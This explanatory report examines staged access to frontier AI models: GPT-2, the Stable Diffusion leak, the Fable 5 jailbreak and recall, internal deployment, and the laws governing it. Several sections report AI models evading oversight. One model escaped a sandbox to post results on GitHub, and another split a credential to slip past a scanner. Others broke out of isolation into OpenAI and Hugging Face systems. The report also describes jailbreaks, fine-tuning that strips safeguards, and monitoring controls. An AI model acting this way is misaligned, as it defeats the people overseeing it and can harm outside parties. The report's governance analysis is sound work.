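# Staged Access to Frontier AI Models: Who Gets a New Model First, and What the Order Changes

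## What staged access is, and how to tell an effect of the order

Staged access means giving different groups access to an AI model at different times, in a chosen order. For example, a company's own staff start using a model once it is trained, a few outside organizations get it some weeks later, and the public gets it later still, or never. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and by 2026 developers in both the United States and China were staging access to their strongest systems.

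Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write prose, write software and answer questions in chemistry, whereas older systems did one job each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, and the reasons for holding it back may no longer apply.

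### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. A developer who wants outsiders to use a model can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight", or offer hosted access. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and users send it requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The host can log those requests, limit their number and close accounts.

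Developers also add safeguards, using training, filters and monitoring to block or limit dangerous uses. Developers may train a model to refuse a request for a weapon recipe, and a separate filter may block the recipe if the model provides it anyway. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, typically a prompt. Developers have made jailbreaks harder, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

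An attacker who has a model's open weights can remove its refusals altogether by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of new examples), which is a better option than a clever prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. It also points out that most users don't need the skill to do this, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

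Whether a model is hosted or released as weights also determines whether it can be withdrawn. A host that discovers a problem can repair the model for every user at once or switch it off. After weights are released, download sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a closed model can be opened later, but this cannot be undone. Staging therefore naturally begins with hosted access and leaves the release of weights, if it happens at all, until last. Even after a host withdraws a model, people keep what it has already given them, including knowledge of any software flaws it found.

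### Who gets access, and to what

Five groups recur in accounts of who gets a model and when:

- the developer's own staff and systems, whose internal use begins before any outside release and sometimes without one;
- trusted partners, outside organizations that the developer chooses to use the model before it is generally available;
- governments, which may test the model, use it, or decide who else can have it;
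- paying customers, from large firms with contracts to individual subscribers;
- the public, which at general availability can sign up like any ordinary customer in a served country, or can download the weights if the developer publishes them.

The order of access varies, and the developer doesn't always choose it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order under which the government gets a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model over security concerns; OpenAI hoped to make it generally available within weeks. In China, according to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API,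 and published the weights last. Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so this account is partly the company's description of itself. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reported early access for selected security partners and a two-week delay in releasing the weights.

A developer can stage several parts of a release, so saying that a group "got the model first" is incomplete. The developer can admit some people before others. It can also release less powerful versions first, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest. And it can hold back functions, such as fine-tuning or the ability to build the model into other software. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted service and moved toward an API about seven months later.

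Of the four things that can vary, outsiders most easily miss the strength of the safeguards. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system, meaning the model together with its filters, interface and instructions. Two customers can therefore use the same weights and have different requests refused. The four also need not loosen together. If a security firm gets a model early with few safeguards and the public later gets the same model with many, the public never receives what the firm had.

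### From closed to open, and the idea of structured access

The best-known map of release options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer releases the system over time and studies the risks between stages.
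3. Hosted access: users type requests into an interface that the developer runs.
4. Cloud-based or API access: outside software can send requests, and sometimes users can fine-tune.
5. Downloadable: users can take the weights but may not get the training data or other components.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including data and code.

A more open release lets outsiders examine a system more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over it. Keeping a system more closed concentrates power in the few organizations that can afford to build one.

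The second level, staged release, fits poorly with the others because it describes how a model moves between levels rather than where it is. Solaiman lists GPT-2 under staged release, for example, although anyone could download it by 2023. The later table that Bengio and colleagues print has seven levels and no staged one; they treat staging as a strategy in which a developer releases a model to progressively larger groups. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, split this strategy in two. In a staged release of weights, the developer first offers hosted access, then releases the weights once confident in them, which nobody can undo. In a gradual release of access, the user base grows but the model stays on machines where the developer can still update or retire it.

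Staged access also depends on keeping the model from people outside the current stage. Stability AI meant to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days in. Solaiman concludes that restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable because researchers share within their circles, though it still creates some barrier.

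Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains why hosting gives so much more control. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Structured access means offering the tool without the information. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who can use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data or turn away users who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

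Withholding some of the information about a model is a poor substitute for structured access. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a replacement online had the whole working model, and the rest could not run it. Shevlane argues that no amount of partial disclosure can limit people to good uses. For the same reason, he does not count GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

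Structured access is easily confused with staged access, but it concerns the terms on which people use a model, while staged access concerns when each group may start. A developer could give everyone the same controlled interface at the same time, which would be structured but not staged, whereas GPT-2's release was staged but not structured.

An obvious objection is that whoever runs the interface holds the power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives no one a say in how others use it, and that governments or civil society bodies could set the terms of access instead of the developer. This is a fair argument against open release as a cure for concentrated power, but power stays largely concentrated until such a body exists.

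### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer has too few chips to serve everyone and starts a waiting list. If it serves people strictly in order of sign-up, it is rationing access without choosing one group over another. If it moves hospitals or its largest accounts ahead, it has chosen the order, and this is staged access whatever caused the shortage. Even when a developer publishes a large model's weights and everyone may download them on release day, people who already own the necessary hardware can use the model first. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can actually use, and estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips.

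An access tier is a lasting difference in what groups may use, such as a permanent restriction to vetted users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes such a restriction for the most capable systems, with hosted access, identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Because no one can be sure in advance that a restriction will be permanent, a workable rule is to call it a stage if the developer has announced a date or condition for ending it, and a tier otherwise, and to reclassify it when the facts change.

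Developers sometimes release a weaker version of a model first. If everyone gets it on the same day, nobody has a head start with that version, but someone usually has the strong version in the meantime, even if only the developer's staff. It therefore makes sense to treat the strong version as the model in question and ask who was using it while the public had the weaker one.

### When an effect belongs to the order

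Much of what people say about staged access is about access itself or the model, not the order in which groups get it. In the rest of this report, something counts as an effect of the order only if it would differ had the same groups received the same model in another order, or all at once.

To apply the test, suppose two freight companies, Alder and Birch, each file 1,000 customs declarations a day. Alder gets 5 percent of them wrong and Birch 8 percent. A new model would cut either firm's error rate to 1 percent, but for the first 100 days the developer has only enough chips to check 1,000 declarations a day. Birch has a ten-year contract with a large importer, which tolerates Birch's 8 percent error rate while a rival's is 5 percent but would leave if the rival's fell to 1 percent and Birch's did not improve.

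| Plan for the first 100 days | Errors the model could have prevented | The importer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Alder first, Birch on day 101 | 7,000 | Moves to Alder |
| Birch first, Alder on day 101 | 4,000 | Stays with Birch |
| Both from day 1, half the capacity each | 5,500 | Stays with Birch |
| Both wait until day 101 | 11,000 | Stays with Birch |
| Both from day 1, with enough chips | 0 | Stays with Birch |

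From day 101 both firms have the model under every plan, and its effect is that together they make 110 fewer errors a day than before. Scarcity accounts for at least 4,000 preventable errors, since no use of the limited chips prevents more errors than giving Birch the model first. The order causes the other 3,000 errors under the Alder-first plan. It also causes the lost contract, which stays lost after the two firms' error rates are equal again.

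If the two firms had been equally careless, the order would have determined which of them suffered the errors without changing the total. The total depends on the order here only because Birch had more to gain from the model than Alder did.

"All at once" is also ambiguous. It can mean that both firms share the model from day 1 or that both wait, and the choice determines whether staging looks better or worse. Giving Alder the model first results in 7,000 errors, compared with 5,500 if both firms share it from day 1 and 11,000 if both wait. Someone defending a staged release will be tempted to compare it with everybody waiting, and a critic with everybody starting at once. The right comparison is whatever the developer would have done if staging had been impossible, which outsiders rarely know.

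Studies rarely provide evidence for the whole table. For example, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) mainly compares firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, with Chinese firms that were barred from the model throughout. This measures the effect of having the model, not the effect of the order. A closer test would compare similar groups that got the same model on different dates, and follow them until well after the last group got it. If the gap between the groups closes soon after the last one gets access, the order mattered for about as long as the wait. If the gap persists, the order may have caused it, provided the early group was not already pulling ahead when the developer picked it.

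## The argument that a narrow release finds faults in time

A developer can test a model only against the uses and attacks that its own staff and contractors think of, and outsiders will think of others. If a few outsiders get the model first, the developer may learn of a fault while it affects hundreds of people and repair it before it affects millions.

The argument holds in a given case only if four claims are all true: early users reveal faults that in-house tests miss, those users resemble later users closely enough, the developer can fix what they find, and the model doesn't leak in the meantime. Finding a fault early is little help if nobody can fix it or if someone posts the weights online.

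### What early users can find

Early users are more likely than staff to find a rare fault simply because there are more of them. Suppose a fault occurs in one request in a million. Fifty in-house testers who each send 20 requests a day will send 30,000 in a month and have about a 3 percent chance of encountering it. A first group of 1,000 users working at the same rate will send 600,000, which raises the chance to about 45 percent, or 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^600,000. After two months, the chance is about 70 percent. A million users would encounter the fault about 20 times on the first day.

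The argument assumes that everyone makes the same kinds of request. If a fault appears only when someone asks about medicines in Portuguese, and the first 1,000 users are American programmers, extending the stage will hardly help, but admitting 20 Brazilian pharmacists might. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards may manage in an afternoon what ordinary users wouldn't do by accident in a year, so the early group's skill probably matters more than its size for finding jailbreaks.

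*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that a wider range of uses comes to light. A separate board could also help with incentives, because a fault that goes unreported doesn't help the developer, and outside auditors may feel they risk losing early access if they share unflattering results.

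### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

The practice began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters.

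OpenAI had no schedule at that point. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. As MIT Technology Review noted, it adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

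Two groups had early access. The public had the smaller versions, so it could find only the faults they shared with the full model. Selected research partners had the full model before its release. OpenAI named four of them in August. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, a center at the Middlebury Institute studied uses by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can recognize text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

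OpenAI's partners did find problems with GPT-2. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model, and the average score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

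Almost none of these findings led to a repair. OpenAI could not remove the model's persuasive writing or ease of fine-tuning, because these were its strengths. The findings did inform the decision to publish. OpenAI wrote in November that the small rise in credibility between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the last one. It also published its detector and a document describing the model's biases. Informing the decision is a weaker benefit than finding and fixing a fault, but it still matters because nobody can recall published weights.

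OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." That is equally consistent with three explanations: staging gave people time to prepare, the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse occurred that OpenAI couldn't see. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more coherent. Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

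Critics mainly complained about hype and closed science. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some saying that OpenAI had withheld the model to generate media attention. Packt Hub collected similar tweets, including one in which Mark Riedl called the announcement a triple win for OpenAI: the work was good, withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing replication, and the company got to talk about saving the world. The criticism may well be fair, but a developer can benefit from withholding a model and still learn from its early users.

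The complaint about closed science bears more directly on fault-finding, because withholding the model left fewer outsiders able to check it. Hugh Zhang made this case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that society has to restrict access to the worst destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everyone knows what they can do. He therefore thought OpenAI should have spread knowledge of GPT-2 as widely as possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. He objected to withholding the model indefinitely, and the schedule OpenAI later adopted partly met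 that objection.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later at Anthropic, has since compared the GPT-2 decision to a trader's problem of being right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) summarized Clark's essay and added that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20 by then.

### Replication and leaks

Even if no one steals the model, a stage can end because another group builds and publishes an equivalent one. OpenAI expected this from the start, and hoped only to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to gain some time for discussion. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model, but he conceded in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made beginner's mistakes in evaluating it, including letting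 training data mix with test data.

Several groups that could have ended the stage by releasing a comparable model chose not to. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover and held back its large versions, and the company Hugging Face declined to release the large GPT-2. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane concludes that staged release depends on this kind of coordination. But by November others had published language models larger than GPT-2, so the final stage can't have protected people from much. OpenAI finished its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case.

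Stable Diffusion is the better-known failure because the model itself leaked, 12 days into its hosted stage by Solaiman's count. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 2022, describes a large early test, with over 10,000 people making 1.7 million images a day. But the company was also offering the weights to researchers who applied for them, and a single recipient who was careless or unwilling to keep them private could leak them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users of the message board 4chan reportedly had the model before its release date and used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities.

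The leak made less difference than this suggests. The database dates the incident to August 17, and Stability AI released the model to everyone on August 22, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). By those dates, the leak brought the misuse forward by about five days. The official release didn't offer much more protection, since users could switch off its filter for offensive images (Mind Matters, 2022). But if Stability AI had planned a six-month stage, the same leak would have eliminated most of it.

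Hosting a model removes the easiest route for a leak, but someone outside the approved group can still get hold of an account. Fortune (2026) listed concerns about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported reasons for the US government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recognizes that the size of the early group is a trade-off, and this holds with or without hosting. More partners can find more faults, but each is another place from which the model can leak.

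### When each release is a small step

A forum post titled *Staged release* doubts that staging is worth much for hosted models. It observes that few releases advance the frontier substantially. A model that does only slightly more than the one people already have can do only slightly more harm, so a narrow release has little to catch. The post adds that staging is unnecessary for a developer that does everything else well: tests that draw out a model's dangerous abilities, a margin of safety in case the tests miss something, safeguards that resist attack, and monitoring for misuse.

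The author makes two exceptions. Staging matters more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or if developers are bad at the other precautions. No developer seemed very good at them at the time. A commenter added a third case, in which the model has weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would reveal. This seems right, and it weakens the main argument, because a model can be only slightly more capable than the last one and still come with a new, badly built safeguard.

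Models improved in larger steps in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software that human experts had studied for decades and combine them into working attacks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for the general public. This is close to the situation in which the skeptical author said staging would matter more.

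It only partly answers the skeptic, however, because the public got Fable 5 rather than Mythos. Anthropic built Fable 5 on the same underlying model as the later Mythos 5, but with much stronger safeguards, and says it gives an attacker nothing unique. If the safeguards work, the step for the public is small and a narrow release has little to catch. If they fail, the public takes the whole step at once, so an early stage for a model like this has to test the safeguards above all.

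### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 became generally available on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before, the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. According to the statement, none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

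Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a narrower bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, and the next day the government issued an export control order that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Early reports did not make clear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Either way, the finding came from specialists looking for faults, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary early users would notice.

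Administration officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model.

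Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and had itself shown Moussouris the report. But its claim is specific enough for others to check, while the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Comparing outputs can't show what else the same gap might have let through, although Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any abilities specific to Mythos.

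The repair went better than any repair of GPT-2 could have. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches for risky requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because Fable 5 is hosted, Anthropic could apply the new safeguard for everyone before restoring access on July 1. However, the safeguard also caused more false alarms during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic questions in biology.

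A longer partner stage like the one Anthropic was already running would probably not have caught the bypass. Amazon, one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, had been able to use Mythos Preview since April. But the partners' models were for finding and fixing software flaws, and Mythos 5, the partners' version of the June model, had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Partners could have used Mythos 5 for another six months without learning much about the safeguards it lacked.

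If partners had first used Fable 5 itself, with all its safeguards, they would have had a better chance of finding the bypass. Amazon's researchers needed two days at most, so a two-week stage might have been enough. Some doubt remains because the pre-launch testers had thousands of hours with the safeguards. They may have missed the bypass, or found similar ones and thought them too small to matter.

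Even an early report might have changed little. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it rated this jailbreak as minor, so it could well have released the model on June 9 anyway and fixed the gap later. Early users can find a fault in time, but someone still has to decide whether it is serious enough to delay the release, and in June 2026 there was no agreed standard for making that decision.

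Anthropic has since begun drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. That was also Anthropic's main argument against the recall, so the draft is hardly a neutral way to judge the June dispute. It would still give a developer and a government definite criteria to argue about before the next release.

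## Internal use: the developer as first user

The first people to use a new frontier model nearly always work for the company that trained it. Internal use begins when the model starts doing the company's work. Engineers who run a half-trained model to check how training is going are still developing it. Once they rely on it to fix bugs in the company's products, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) would class it as deployed, even though no customer can use it. The distinction is unclear in practice, since a single session may both fix a bug and teach the engineers how the model behaves.

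Internal use can continue after release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work for its developer, such as generating training data, even if customers have it too. That makes sense for judging risk, but for judging the order of access, the important period is when only the developer has the model.

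### How staff use differs from public use

Staff may have a different version of the model. Kwon and Casper report that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. For instance, someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon learns little if it refuses to answer.

Staff also have broader access than customers. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or let it direct other AI systems. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic often gave the model more permissions and less human supervision than it gave earlier models. The company had found the model unusually reliable, but on rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

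With these permissions, a model can do work that no customer could give it, such as analyzing private user data, launching training runs and writing code for its own successor. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's code.

### How long the stage lasts

Anthropic has given an unusually clear date for internal access to one model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests), staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on April 7, and even then gave the model only to selected partners. The public got Fable 5 instead, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview.

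OpenAI has published less about its dates. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described limited staff use of a model that could work for very long periods without help. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, so it had the model by then. The company gave no date for first staff use or for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring had covered all tool use by OpenAI's Astra model since August 7, so Astra was running inside the company by then, and possibly well before. Comparable dates for 2025 models don't seem to be public, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models.

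### What the developer gains

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal use could matter a lot because researchers' labor is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A company that automates some of this labor can build a better model sooner, use that model to work even faster, and extend its lead over close rivals. It would then have a reason to release less, since each release gives competitors the same help.

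The size of the advantage depends on how much of the research speeds up. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If that applied to all research, 42 days with the model would produce 168 days' worth of work, a lead of 126 days over an equally good company without such help. But experiments have to wait for computing time, and faster programming doesn't shorten that wait. If only half the work speeds up, research overall goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast, and the lead falls to about 25 days. Rivals also have their own models, so Anthropic's real lead from those weeks was probably even smaller.

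The order of access affects a developer's lead over its rivals, but not how much the model speeds up its own research. If rivals had also received Mythos Preview on February 24, Anthropic's research would have gone just as fast, but the model would have given it no advantage over them. Some internal stage is unavoidable, because somebody has to run a model before anyone can decide whether to release it. But the developer can choose how long that stage lasts and how much work the model does during it.

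The developer also learns things that outsiders can't check. When a model is on sale, regulators can hear about it from users, researchers and journalists, but when a model is internal, they know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit trial protocols before testing. If a developer says its internal model is only slightly better than its public one, a government has few ways to check.

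### What staff use can catch

One reply is that the argument for a narrow release applies to staff too, since they can find faults before any outsider has the model. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is good evidence for this. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on the public website GitHub. In another case, when a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

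OpenAI's tests before staff use had missed this behavior. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

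However, the faults weren't entirely contained. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other participants in the related public contest had already seen it and used the method in several record-setting entries. This did no obvious harm, but it shows that a model that can reach the internet can affect outsiders even when all its users are employees.

A much worse case came in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running models with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

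This was a test rather than ordinary staff work, but it weakens the argument that the internal stage is safe because it has few users. Having few users limits harm that builds up a little with each user, such as harm from bad medical advice, but a model that can break into another company can do so in a single session.

### Trade secrets and outside checks

Developers also have reasons to keep internal use private. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors or push them to speed up their own research. A detailed description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them.

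Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public summaries and give the remaining details to regulators or auditors bound to confidentiality. Developers would disclose, for example, how long internal models run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. This seems to address the worry about competitors well, but Charnock and colleagues concede that developers might still fear how a regulator would interpret what they report.

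Outside inspection can find problems. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from a secure room on site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

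### What the law reaches

Product laws usually apply once something reaches the market, and a purely internal model never does. Kwon and Casper examined how far the main AI laws, as they stood in January 2026, cover such models.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it reaches internal use | Covers systems "put into service" for the developer's "own use" | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Nearly the same duty, for models with some connection to New York |
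| What regulators receive | A general safety framework, with detailed model reports once a model is on the market | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | The same summaries, and a registration that developers renew every two years |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Throughout the model's life, even without a release | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

Europe's rules are the hardest to interpret. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company speeding up its commercial model development shouldn't qualify. They also point to a recital (an explanatory passage) under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the law covers most internal models in practical use. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes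 that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes training code for the next commercial model could arguably be either covered or exempt.

The two state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how many hours they use it, or how much the company depends on the results.

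Another weakness is that a model can change after it is assessed. Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the developer decides whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose. The next quarterly report will contain a summary but no test data, and neither state can verify it. California protects certain employees who report dangers, which may be the best check available; Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code and weights, but officials would need to know which company to ask.

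Companies had begun adapting to these rules by May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches its practices to the California law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment, but this wording does not commit OpenAI to testing every model before staff start using it. Charnock and colleagues (2026) still found that neither the law nor the code specified what developers should disclose about internal use.

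### Company reviews before staff use

OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for models at the top risk level, "Critical," regardless of release plans. For models one level below, it required OpenAI to reduce the risks before deployment. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and a finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

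The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would form a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation, but OpenAI called this an aspiration.

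OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and outside release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. During research, the model stays in a sandbox without internet access. When staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this access a major change in risk.

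Before that change, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. Staff versions have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as public versions. The difference in configuration that Kwon and Casper describe may therefore now be smaller for ordinary staff work at OpenAI than for its research.

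Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

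The people who review these decisions mostly answer to OpenAI. An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI lists outside testing among the steps before public release of its most capable models, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

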